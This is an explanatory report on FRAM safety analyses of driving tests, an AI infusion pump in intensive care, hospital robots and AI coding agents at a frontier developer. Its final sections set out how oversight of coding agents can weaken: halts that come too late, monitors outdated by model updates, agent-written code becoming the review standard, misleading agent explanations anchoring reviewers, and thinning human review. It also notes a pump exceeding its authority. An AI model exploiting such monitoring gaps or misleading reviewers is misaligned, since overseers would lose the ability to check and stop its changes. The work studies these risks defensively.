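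| Altered vehicle and conditions | Accuracy | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | Accuracy of the crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle, original | 79% | 81% | 0% | 96% |
| Lead vehicle, truck | 75% | 86% | 33% | 79% |
| Lead vehicle, fog and rain | 64% | 78% | 0% | 82% |
| Oncoming vehicle, original | 53% | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| Oncoming vehicle, truck | 27% | 29% | 25% | 47% |
| Oncoming vehicle, fog and rain | 53% | 54% | 50% | 87% |

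The model passed the 70% threshold only for the lead vehicle, and not in fog and rain. The crude rule did better in every row.

The counts explain why the first row combines 81% with 0%. The researchers examined 28 functions. The model predicted that 23 would change, and 22 of them did. It predicted that the other five would stay the same, but they all changed. The correct-rejection rate of 0% is based on the only function that stayed the same, so it is very weak evidence that the model predicts badly. The 79% is also weak evidence that it predicts well, because almost every function changed and the model mostly predicted change.

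A designer would want to know whether a coupling in the diagram makes a change more likely. When the oncoming cars sped up under the original conditions, it made hardly any difference, since five of the eight functions with a predicted change did change, as did four of the seven without one. With the truck, only two of the eight changed, compared with five of the other seven. The researchers considered using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for lopsided samples, but judged it too harsh for such a wide-ranging model. A coefficient of zero means that the predictions are no better than chance. On these counts it would have been about −0.09 for the lead vehicle under the original conditions, 0.05 for the oncoming one, and −0.46 for the oncoming one with the truck.

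The test's design may partly explain this result. The researchers identified changes by comparing each driver's altered run with a single normal run by the same person, but a person's driving varies from run to run anyway. They measured the size of each difference regardless of its direction, so random variations could not cancel out. Some functions may therefore have seemed to change when the drivers were only varying as usual. The researchers say that repeating the normal runs would have shown how much this usual variation was, but that the sessions were already long.

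The other 20 drivers had a countdown on the display and instructions to overtake before it ran out. Under the original conditions, predictions for this group were 79% accurate for the lead vehicle and 47% accurate for the oncoming one. With the truck, ten of 15 predictions for the oncoming vehicle were correct (67%), compared with four of 15 (27%) for the drivers without a timer. These counts are too small to be strong evidence of an effect of time pressure, and the drivers' answers afterwards gave no clear sign that the timer had made them feel pressed.

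### Calibrating a model and validating it

The Munich researchers concluded that their model could be calibrated but not validated. Calibrating a model means adjusting it where it disagrees with observation, while validating it means showing that it can stand in for the real system for some purpose.

The reason is partly practical, since the researchers altered only two of the 210 functions they would have had to test. It is also hard to change one function while holding the rest constant. A weaving lead vehicle affects how the driver follows, but may also make the driver anxious, which could affect almost everything else. The researchers doubted that any experiment could alter certain mental functions, such as judging whether a gap is long enough, in isolation.

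FRAM assumes that outcomes depend on combinations of variability, so a function may respond only when several of its inputs vary together. A test that alters one input at a time could therefore miss a real coupling, and testing every combination is impossible in a model of this size. A model is also valid, at best, for one instantiation, so a successful test in dry weather does not validate it for fog.

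In the original conditions, 13 predictions were wrong, six for the lead vehicle and seven for the oncoming one, and the researchers said that the couplings involved needed updating. Updating them is sensible, but the corrected model would fit those drives because the researchers had adjusted it to fit, so only new drives could show whether it had become better at predicting. If every failed prediction leads to another correction, no result can count against the model. Grabbe comes close to admitting this by calling a FRAM model "partly tautological", since its results are only partly falsifiable.

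Grabbe's thesis, for which Hollnagel was an examiner, includes a later check of the same model. Grabbe changed who controlled which vehicle in the model, without testing any new drivers, and asked whether the results were plausible. Global variability was lowest when a person and automation shared control of the overtaking car, and highest when automation drove both that car and the oncoming one. Grabbe had expected this and treats it as support for the model. But automation was already more variable in the model because of the experts' ratings, so adding more of it was likely to raise the total. The check shows that the calculations give sensible results, but it provides little evidence about real traffic.

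The thesis also argues that a high hit rate matters more than a high correct-rejection rate, because overlooking an effect can be dangerous while a false alarm mostly wastes time. This is a reasonable priority for safety work, but it makes the first row of the table worrying, because five of the six wrong predictions for the lead vehicle were misses.

This affects a proposal in the 2021 study, where Grabbe and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce the enormous amount of testing that automated cars need by concentrating on the risk functions. A car that failed on those would need no further tests. Using the list to decide what to test first seems fine, since a failure there is informative even if the ranking is wrong, but using it to decide what to leave out would be risky, because many functions changed although no effect on them was predicted. The researchers were more cautious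 in 2022, when they wrote that the approach was not suitable for final decisions about approving safety-critical designs.

### How much depends on the analyst

A method is reliable if different people get the same result with it, or if one person gets the same result twice. A reliable method can still be invalid, since two analysts can agree and both be wrong, but a method whose results depend on who uses it can't be consistently right.

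The Munich researchers thought it unlikely that two analysts would produce matching FRAM models of the same work, or even that one analyst would do so on different occasions. FRAM has no fixed rules for how much detail to include. The researchers therefore thought large models were unsuited to the usual test of repeating an analysis and comparing the results. They instead recommended combining documents, interviews, observation and expert review, as they had done.

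Using several sources probably makes a model better, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the team. If analysts are likely to disagree, that is a good reason to measure how much they do. In the overtaking study, the choices that could have changed the ranking include the functions, the scores for lateness and imprecision, the eight multipliers in the formula and the cut-off. The seven reviewers commented on an existing model, and people who start from someone else's diagram are less likely to notice what is missing from it. The researchers later suggested that reviewers first build their own model and then compare. They also recommended repeat tests on small FRAM models.

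The 2023 comparison of STPA and FRAM on manual work does not fill this gap, because only one analyst used FRAM.

The result of such a test would depend heavily on how agreement is measured. A model with 285 functions has 80,940 possible couplings if each function could affect every other. If two analysts started from the same list of functions and each drew 800 couplings at random, they would agree on about 98% of the possible couplings, because both would leave out nearly all of them, but only about eight of the couplings they drew would be the same. A less misleading measure is the number of couplings both analysts drew as a share of those drawn by at least one of them, which here would be about 0.5%.

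## An AI infusion pump in intensive care

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes an English project on how to make an AI-controlled infusion pump safe in an intensive care unit. An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate. The unit did not yet have an AI pump to test, so the researchers studied how it gave infusions with its existing pumps, to find out what an AI pump would have to fit into. They published their final report in February 2022.

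Infusions are an obvious candidate for automation. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England's National Health Service, and studies that found errors in giving a drug were five times as likely with intravenous doses as with others. A patient in this unit may receive 6 to 12 infusions at the same time.

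### One patient at three levels of automation

The project team wrote three versions of a scenario about a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) who needs insulin through a pump.

| | Manual | Automated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | The nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand | The system reads barcodes | The system reads barcodes |
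| Starting the infusion | The nurse programs the pump and presses the button | The pump programs itself and needs no final confirmation | As in the automated version |
| Controlling the insulin | The nurse reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate according to a protocol | A pre-programmed protocol applies, and the system calls the nurse if known facts, such as steroid treatment, make it likely to fail | The pump chooses a protocol and adapts it to continuous blood sugar readings, within preset limits |

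Much of the nurse's routine work disappears in the automated version, before the pump makes any real decisions about treatment.

The researchers used the scenario in 26 interviews between May and November 2019, with four former patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. People in every group thought that AI might reduce errors, since software does not get tired or distracted, and nobody objected to AI in general. One patient said that people tend to accept whatever the NHS tells them is safe. If so, the hospital can't count on patients to question a new pump. Sujan and colleagues were more cautious than their interviewees, because people had similar hopes for earlier automation, and accident investigations showed that those hopes were too simple.

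### How the unit gives infusions now

*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's FRAM model. The team included a nurse, doctors and a pharmacist from the unit, along with safety and human factors specialists. They met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019, and the specialists walked through the process on the ward twice. The finished model has 38 functions in seven areas, from ordering a drug to recording that the patient received it.

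The researchers looked for places where staff face conflicting demands, and asked how staff cope. They deliberately left out ordinary failures, such as forgetting a step. They also didn't sort variability into good and bad, although a FRAM analyst normally would.

Prescribing often differs from the official procedure, in which a doctor writes a full prescription and then a nurse gives the drug. According to the project's final report, written prescriptions are rarely complete, and the FRAM analysts asked why this happens and why incomplete prescriptions often work. In an emergency, the doctor may be busy putting a line into a large vein and can only say aloud what the patient needs. A written order may say just "fluids". If an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, the nurse may continue it, expecting a new order to follow.

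This often works because the nurse usually has only one patient and knows that patient well. If a missing detail seems important, the nurse asks the doctor, and otherwise fills it in later. When a doctor orders a high-risk drug aloud, two nurses should hear the order. Nurses also record what they gave in their own notes, and staff review the prescription chart at each shift change. However, every spoken order gives the nurse the extra job of making sure a written one follows.

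Double checks create another conflict. A second nurse should check each infusion before it starts, but nurses should also stay with their own patients. In an invented example, a unit with 20 patients starts 12 infusions or fresh syringes per patient each day, and each check takes four minutes. Nurses would then spend a total of 16 hours a day away from their own patients.

Staff resolve this by judging the risk. A trainee giving a dangerous drug gets a thorough check, while an experienced nurse giving a familiar one may get a quick confirmation, a check after the infusion has started, or none. The two nurses often check together, which is faster than two independent checks but probably catches fewer errors. The second nurse also sees how the colleague is coping and how the patient looks, a benefit the procedure doesn't mention.

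This problem also occurs elsewhere. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of infusions in a veterinary hospital, cites earlier research which found that time pressure, interruptions and a lack of resources led staff to skip double checks or do them superficially.

The model relies heavily on a few clinicians, especially the nurse. They came from a single unit and also co-wrote the paper. The model explains convincingly why staff adapt, but it can't show how often an adaptation goes wrong, because the researchers didn't count errors or set out to look for them. A designer who reads that quick checks save time still has to find out how many wrong doses they miss.

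### Wrong labels and a pump that exceeds its authority

The SAM project used two other methods to look for what could go wrong. SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, dates from the 1980s and was first used in the nuclear industry. An analyst breaks a job into steps and checks each step against a list of 24 kinds of error, such as omitting a check or doing the right thing to the wrong object. For every credible error, the analyst records its consequences, the conditions that make it more likely, and possible remedies.

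The SAM analysts used SHERPA to look for slips such as putting a label on the wrong syringe. This slip matters more as the pump becomes more automated. A barcode scanner reads the label and not the drug, so a syringe with the wrong label would pass the check. In the automated version of the scenario, the pump would then start without anyone looking at it first. The unit already buys insulin in ready-made syringes, which moves the labelling to a pharmacy and makes it more consistent, though the pharmacy could still make a mistake.

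A bow-tie analysis puts one dangerous event in the middle of a diagram, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. The analyst then adds barriers on the left that should prevent the event and barriers on the right that should limit the harm. In SAM, the bow-tie analysis identified the hazard of a pump that wrongly treats actions outside clinical guidelines as permitted. This hazard mainly concerns the autonomous version, which is supposed to adapt the protocol to the patient. Its designers therefore have to specify exactly how far it may change the protocol.

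A hard limit on the infusion rate would be a barrier on the left of such a diagram, and a nurse's hourly check would be one on the right. Suppose a faulty rate would make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low in 45 minutes, and the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two checks. With hourly checks, there is a 25% chance that the next one comes too late. If a busy night stretches the interval to 90 minutes, the chance rises to 50%. The diagram would look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know how often nurses actually check, and a FRAM study is a good way to find out.

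### Lessons for the pump's design

The project's first lesson was that the pump should support the way staff adapt. Furniss and colleagues warn that a system that blocked a drug until a doctor had written the prescription could be disastrous in an emergency. A better design might let a nurse start an infusion on a spoken order, record who gave the order, and remind the doctor to confirm it. This is compatible with the result of the bow-tie analysis, because nurses' need for some freedom to depart from the procedure doesn't imply that the pump should have the same freedom.

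Designers should also preserve the awareness that staff gain from routine tasks. A nurse who adjusts a patient's insulin by hand will notice that the patient needs more and more of it, which can mean an infection is getting worse. An autonomous pump would raise the dose itself, and the blood sugar readings would look normal. The pump could partly compensate by displaying the dose trend and alerting the nurse to a sharp rise. Other information would be harder to replace. *Assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments* (2025) points out that autonomous technology in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside, where they see much that no sensor on the pump records.

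Finally, designers need to plan the handover between the pump and the nurse. In the automated version, the system calls the nurse when its protocol is unlikely to work, so the nurse has to handle the difficult cases without much of the practice that easy ones provide. The nurse would need to see the recent readings, the current rate, and the reason for the call. The pump also has to take back control. For example, staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions when a patient goes for a CT scan, and an insulin pump that adapts to its patient must then account for the time without insulin.

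These lessons are predictions about a future pump, because the FRAM model describes work with existing pumps and the project did not measure how nurses performed with an AI one. The University of York reports that the team took its recommendations to professional, NHS and standards bodies, and that related work led to a white paper on human factors in healthcare AI.

### SHERPA and FRAM applied to patients who get worse after surgery

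Mark Sujan, who worked on SAM, also led a more direct comparison of SHERPA and FRAM. In this 2024 study, he and his colleagues applied both methods to a 54-bed emergency surgery unit in England, where staff must notice when a patient is getting worse and call for help in time. Earlier research found that the rate of "failure to rescue", meaning deaths after such a decline, ranges from 8% to 18% across surgical settings.

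The two methods led to different accounts of how nurses measure vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. In the SHERPA analysis, the nurse may take the measurements too late, misread them or fail to see what they mean, perhaps because of a heavy workload or a lack of experience. In the FRAM analysis, a sensible nurse might be late because the patient is asleep or another patient seems more urgent. The FRAM analysis also describes how a doctor who is worried about a patient may compensate by asking for more frequent measurements and telling the nurse to call sooner than the protocol requires.

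The recommendations differed too.

| Subject | After SHERPA | After FRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Ensure adequate numbers and rely less on agency staff | Forecast busy periods and move staff to match |
| Communication | Train staff in teamwork and in a standard way to report concerns | Create shared workspaces and reduce barriers of rank |
| Plans for patients | Make sure every patient has one on admission | Include the ways in which the patient's condition might develop |
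| Technology | Buy usable software and enough equipment | Consider machine-learning tools that predict which patients will get worse |

Each SHERPA recommendation addresses an identified error, so a manager can see its purpose. But most of the recommendations are familiar, and a hospital that could easily ensure adequate staffing, for example, would presumably have done so already. The FRAM recommendations are broader, and many are beyond the authority of the team that would receive them. They also follow less directly from the model, and Sujan and colleagues accept that learning about everyday work doesn't translate directly into specific improvements.

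The same researcher applied both methods, so one analysis could have influenced the other. The FRAM analysis also drew on far more evidence, with 31 interviews and 14 workshops, while four clinicians contributed to the SHERPA analysis. In the workshops, the researchers asked people how to strengthen the unit's ability to monitor, respond, learn and anticipate, which would tend to produce broad suggestions whatever the diagram looked like. Sujan and colleagues present the study as a reflection on their own practice and do not claim that either method is better.

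In their FRAM analysis, doctors begin to respond less if nurses raise concerns too often without good reason. This is relevant to the analysis's advice about prediction tools, because frequent false alarms from a machine-learning tool could have the same effect and could also weaken the response to nurses' own concerns.

### A robot that hands over dressings

Researchers in Munich have used FRAM to work out what a hospital robot should do. For *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026) observed 28 dressing changes after gallbladder removals and hernia repairs on a surgical ward. A doctor or nurse treats the wound while an assistant opens sterile packages and hands over the contents. The researchers want a robot to take the assistant's place.

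They fitted the dressing trolley with a scanner to record every item, and an observer pressed a key whenever the two people exchanged materials or questions. They had first tried to record how long each person spoke, but learned little from this because the patient and the person treating the wound talked almost constantly. Requests to the assistant were rare. The assistant usually stood nearby with the next item ready, and the person treating the wound reached for it.

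A textbook procedure for the same job has eight steps, from preparing the materials to throwing away the waste, but leaves out where to stand and when to keep quiet. The FRAM model adds what the assistant must know before preparing each item. For example, sometimes nobody can choose the dressing until the old one is off and the wound is visible.

The researchers conclude that a robot should bring items that belong together, such as a swab and forceps, without a separate request for each, and should show that it is ready without speaking. Interviews with a senior doctor, a hygiene expert and a medical student revealed a problem that nobody could have learned about from the scanner. If a patient hears the robot correct a doctor and the doctor disregards the correction, the patient may lose confidence in the doctor, so the robot should phrase its advice as a suggestion.

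This is a good use of FRAM, because the requirements come from details that a written procedure leaves out. But 28 observations show little beyond the usual pattern. If a complication arises in one dressing change in 20, there is a 24% chance that none of the 28 would include it. If it arises in one in 50, the chance is 57%. Stabenow and colleagues suggest translating each function into an ability of the robot. A robot designed this way would be unprepared for anything the observers did not see. They did not deploy a robot, so nobody yet knows whether staff would take an item from a robot as easily as from a colleague.

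### Hospital work before and after an AI tool

The obvious next study would compare FRAM models of the same work before and after the introduction of an AI tool. No such study of a hospital seems to be available, but researchers have made similar comparisons using other methods.

*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) reports interviews with NHS staff before and after they began using AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Some radiographers, who take the images, worried beforehand that it would disrupt their work, but afterwards they found the new process more streamlined. Most participants noticed little or no change in their workload, but three radiologists who regularly read chest X-rays said it slowed them down. They felt obliged to question each of the software's findings, though one said more than 90% were not significant. That radiologist estimated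 reading perhaps 1,400 images a week instead of 1,500.

A 7% drop is easy to overlook, but it will leave 1,200 images waiting after 12 weeks if 1,500 still arrive each week. A FRAM analyst would trace how the delay affects the people who depend on the reports. The interviews are also a reason for caution about SAM, because some staff expected trouble that didn't come and others met a drawback that most radiologists had not expected. SAM's interviewees had only an imagined pump to discuss.

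*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) describes how radiologists at two Beijing hospitals worked before and after they received software that finds lung nodules. A junior radiologist still writes the report and a senior one still reviews it, but both can now consult the software's findings. As with two reviews that run on the same model, both radiologists could now miss a nodule because the software missed it.

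Hospitals could run a before-and-after FRAM study fairly easily, since they usually know months ahead that a new tool is coming. Showing that the study made patients safer would be harder. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* (2025), on blood-thinning drugs around surgery, notes that few healthcare studies have both used FRAM and tested the resulting improvements. Sujan, Pickup and de Vos (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, warn that gaps in the guidance on FRAM can lead people to misuse the method and be disappointed. van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026), in *Enhancing team process improvement*, studied what helps and hinders hospital teams that use FRAM to improve how they check patients' medicines at discharge.

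FRAM may also suit an infusion pump better than it suits most medical AI. An infusion has a clear beginning and end, and an analyst can list the activities in between. *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process* (2025), a study in an emergency department, suggests that FRAM is less suitable for work without such clear boundaries, including diagnosis, for which most healthcare AI has been developed. An analyst could still model a narrow part of diagnosis, such as how a radiologist reads one scan, but might then miss effects outside that part, such as a doctor ordering fewer tests because the AI found nothing.

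## AI coding agents inside a frontier developer

Like an infusion, a change to a company's software has fairly clear boundaries, which makes it another good subject for FRAM. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś, applies FRAM and two other methods to a company that develops frontier AI models (the most capable ones) and lets its own coding agent work on its software. The stakes are higher than at most software companies because the agent may edit the programs that train, test and monitor AI models.

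### Loss of control at an imaginary company

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop AI's changes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. These changes may affect code, infrastructure, or the way the company tests and releases models. Ordinary bugs and security lapses count only if they contribute to such a state.

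Some researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for a permanent loss of human oversight. Under the definition with a time limit, however, a company could lose control for an afternoon and then regain it. OpenAI came fairly close to losing control on 20 September, when a training run continued for two and a half hours after its automatic shutdown failed, although no serious harm followed. The time limit makes the definition practical, but applying it requires estimating how quickly an agent's changes could do serious harm.

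The company in the analysis is imaginary. The researchers constructed it from public documents, mainly AI developers' safety frameworks, the reports they publish with new models, and legislation. They assume it already monitors its agents, has people review code before merging it, restricts what at least some agents can run, and investigates incidents, and they ask which risks remain. They didn't watch anyone work, so even their FRAM model describes work-as-imagined.

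They set aside fault trees, which trace an outcome to failures of individual parts and need an identifiable triggering event. The objection about parts is overstated, as the drawbridge example shows. The objection about triggering events is stronger, because a developer might gradually lose control over a year without any event an analyst could put in the tree.

They also decided against estimating probabilities, because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, nobody has an agreed way to break one down into steps, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. Like Mylius's similar argument, this is a good reason not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but a weaker reason not to measure what a company can, such as how many planted defects its reviewers miss.

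### Duties with no named owner

The researchers began by reviewing the company's stated plans using System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method from a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst takes a document that describes how people intend to run a system, lists who controls what and what feedback they get, then looks for missing parts. AI developers don't publish a single document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their imaginary company by combining the public sources.

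They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, of three main kinds.

- Four duties had no named owner: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter, pausing or restricting the AI, and reporting incidents.
- The documents described mechanisms that enforce rules, such as a list of commands the agent may run, but did not specify who writes the rules or keeps them up to date.
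- One named official could expand the use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but nobody had the matching power to reduce it.

The lack of a rule-writer matters because code review examines one change at a time. Suppose a team grants 40 small exceptions to the agent's permissions over a year, each for a good reason. Every exception could pass review even if nobody would have approved all 40 together.

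These are gaps in what companies publish, and the companies may well have owners for all of these duties. The researchers' list of sources omits OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, which extends the company's risk assessment to some internal uses of its models. OpenAI's August rules on pausing an activity after an unresolved alert also partly supply the missing power to restrict a model. The gaps are therefore most useful as a list of questions for developers. Regulators have a strong reason to ask about the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because California law requires both.

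### A halt command that comes too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew a small control structure. A safety team oversees the developers and the agent, a developer instructs the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The safety team can halt the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The developer can also halt it, give it new instructions or change its permissions.

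One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. One unsafe control action that leads to it is a halt command that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues give two reasons the command might come late. Staff may know they should halt the agent but have to wait for approval, or the warning may be sitting in a queue. In both cases, every part of the system can be working correctly.

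OpenAI reports that it reviews its coding agents' activity within about 30 minutes. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time. A review within half an hour may be soon enough to catch a bug in a test program, but it would be too late to stop a command that deletes data.

Halting an agent can also do damage. If it stops halfway through an operation, it may leave a database with the old records deleted and the new ones not yet written. If the alarm was false, staff may hesitate to halt an agent the next time.

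The full analysis produced about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers condensed into 35 general types. One type is a technical fault that prevents a command from reaching the agent, which resembles the failed shutdown at OpenAI three months later. But almost any incident would probably resemble one of 35 broad types, so the match is only modest evidence that the analysis was accurate.

### The FRAM model

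The researchers used FRAM to ask whether control could weaken even if every safeguard worked as intended. Their model has four foreground functions and two background ones, and they dropped FRAM's default assumption that technology is stable.

| Function | Who performs it | Outputs | How the outputs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | A developer | Instructions, approvals of the agent's actions, submitted changes | Instructions may be precise or vague, and approvals careful or automatic |
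| To generate and execute code changes | The AI agent and the software that runs it | Code with an explanation; logs | From sound code to code with a subtle defect; the explanation may be accurate or misleading |
| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks, an AI reviewer, a human reviewer and the release software | Code in use | From close examination to quick approval |
| To monitor and oversee agent activity | An automated monitor and human analysts | A risk score | May miss a problem, raise a false alarm or come late |
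| To provide development infrastructure and compute | Platform engineers | Computing power, access to files and networks, logging tools | Assumed constant |
| To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints | Safety and security staff, managers | The agent's standing instructions and permissions, review rules, alert thresholds, coding standards | Assumed constant during one task |

The developer gives the agent a task. The agent writes code and an explanation, and the developer submits both as a proposed change. After the checks and the review, the change becomes part of the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. Meanwhile the monitor goes through the logs.

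Four sources of variability affect the reviewer's decision to accept or reject: the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the monitor's risk score, and the company's review rules. A reviewer may therefore face a vague task, a subtle defect, a missing score and an outdated rule at once. In the model, the agent's work is not coupled directly to the review, because it arrives inside the developer's submission. A reviewer could easily mistake the submission for a sign that the developer has checked the code.

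The risk score often arrives too late to help the reviewer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, so the company may merge the change before the monitor produces a score. The late check report in the earlier code review example caused the same problem.

Carlucci and colleagues also left out of their model any resources they assumed are always available, such as reviewers' time, which is probably the scarcest resource in most companies that use coding agents heavily. They do mention pressure on reviewers when they discuss how safeguards weaken, but the diagram has no coupling through which a surge in changes could reduce the time for each review.

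### Four ways for safeguards to weaken

The researchers looked for combinations in which several functions were each still performing acceptably. They describe four patterns.

**Safeguards loosen together.** The people who set policy influence all four foreground functions. Over several months they grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules alone as the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and false alarms, so all of them reduce the margin of safety.

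Suppose that automated checks, human review and monitoring each independently miss 10% of serious defects, so that 0.1% get past all three. If each safeguard loosens until it misses 20%, 0.8% get past, eight times as many. If the agent also writes twice as many changes with the same share of defects, 16 times as many go undetected, although the person in charge of any one safeguard would have seen its miss rate only double.

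**A model update makes the monitoring out of date.** The developer replaces the agent's model overnight, but the alert thresholds and the analysts' expectations are still based on months of experience with the old one. If the new model works differently, the monitor may raise many more false alarms, miss a new kind of mistake, or both. Anthropic's analysts have been reading about 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. If an update tripled a team's weekly flags from 30 to 90 and the team could still read only 30, two thirds would go unread. The clinic's nurses had a similar problem when an update made errors harder to see.

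**Agent-written code becomes the standard.** Suppose an agent tends to store times without a time zone. A reviewer misses this once, and the code is merged. The agent reads that code before its next task, stores times the same way, and writes tests that expect this format. A year later, a reviewer compares a new change with the surrounding code and finds that it matches, and every test passes. The agent's habit is now part of the standard that reviewers and tests apply to its work.

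**The agent's explanation anchors the reviewer.** The reviewer receives the code and the explanation together, and probably reads the explanation first. The agent might write that the change removes a redundant check. The reviewer then confirms that the check is gone, but doesn't ask whether it was redundant. Carlucci and colleagues think that this affects careful reviewers too, so more time would not fully solve it. A reviewer could read the code first and write down what it seems to do, though this would make every review slower.

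### Discarded patterns and suggestions from a language model

The researchers discarded two other patterns. In one, confidential information left the company as a side effect of the agent's work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In the other, the software behind the safeguards gradually got worse, which turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. Reporting these patterns is useful because readers of FRAM studies seldom learn which ideas failed.

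They used a language model to help find couplings between functions, to suggest patterns, and to draft the loss scenarios for the STPA. They warn that this may have skewed which possibilities they considered, and they treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list. They had no operational data, so the four patterns are hypotheses, which they decline to rank by likelihood or severity. They leave out agents that deliberately work against their safeguards, which is a serious omission for a study of loss of control.

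The researchers recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel. This order suits outsiders, who can read a company's documents but can't interview its staff. A developer studying its own agents could begin by asking reviewers how they spend a busy day.

### A company that doubled its code changes

The best evidence on how review changes under pressure comes from outside the frontier developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 code changes that 802 developers made between January 2024 and April 2026 at a company that sells customer support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged.

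The average developer made 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90% of the changes. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. An AI tool reviewed 84% of changes, up from about 19%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

The percentages don't show how much the numbers of changes rose or fell. The table assumes 100 changes in early 2025 and applies the reported shares to the larger later volume.

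| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers remained active and commented on more changes in total than before, but nine times as many changes received no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

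Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a lot of bad code would have led to more reverts and bug fixes.

A steady revert rate doesn't show that reviews are as good as before, because a better model can mask weaker review. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes used to contain a serious defect and reviewers caught six, so four got through. A better model then writes only six defective changes per 100, and hurried reviewers catch two. Four still get through and the revert rate stays the same, but reviewers now catch a third of the defects instead of 60%. If a later update brought the number of defective changes back to 10 and reviewers still caught a third, nearly seven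 would get through.

A revert also requires someone to notice a problem and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The kind of oversight weakness Carlucci and colleagues describe might not lead to a revert for years.

The study supports one part of the pattern in which safeguards loosen together. Volume put pressure on reviewers, and human review became thinner. The data don't show whether monitoring or permissions also loosened, so the study can't show that several safeguards weakened at once. Part of this thinning was deliberate, since towards the end the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

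Meta faces similar pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with more than 80% of the increase due to AI agents, and that each change had about twice as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta responded by letting low-risk changes through with little human involvement, so that reviewers can concentrate on risky ones. This seems better than rushing every review, provided someone keeps checking which changes the system classifies as low-risk.

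### How people review AI-written code

Reviewers do not seem especially lenient towards AI-written code. In a study of 718 companies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that after companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and authors had to revise a larger share of changes. A study by He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, and were about as likely to get a human review. The thinning of review in their company therefore seems to be due more to volume than to misplaced trust in AI.

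*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61% said they require more evidence before they approve an AI-written change. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These are only stated intentions, and even sincere ones don't help with changes that nobody has time to open.

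*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of AI-written changes to open-source software on the code-hosting site GitHub received no review. But many of these were in projects with no comparable human-written changes in the sample. In projects that had both, 29% of AI-written changes and 35% of human-written ones had no review. By the study's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones.

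The reviews did differ in content. In those projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Excluding these and other commands to automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per AI-written change and 0.74 per human-written one. A company that counted any human comment as oversight would miss this difference.

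AI reviewers fill some of the gap, but they may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% of engineers and managers said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 85% of review conversations started by an AI agent ended with the agent's first contribution.

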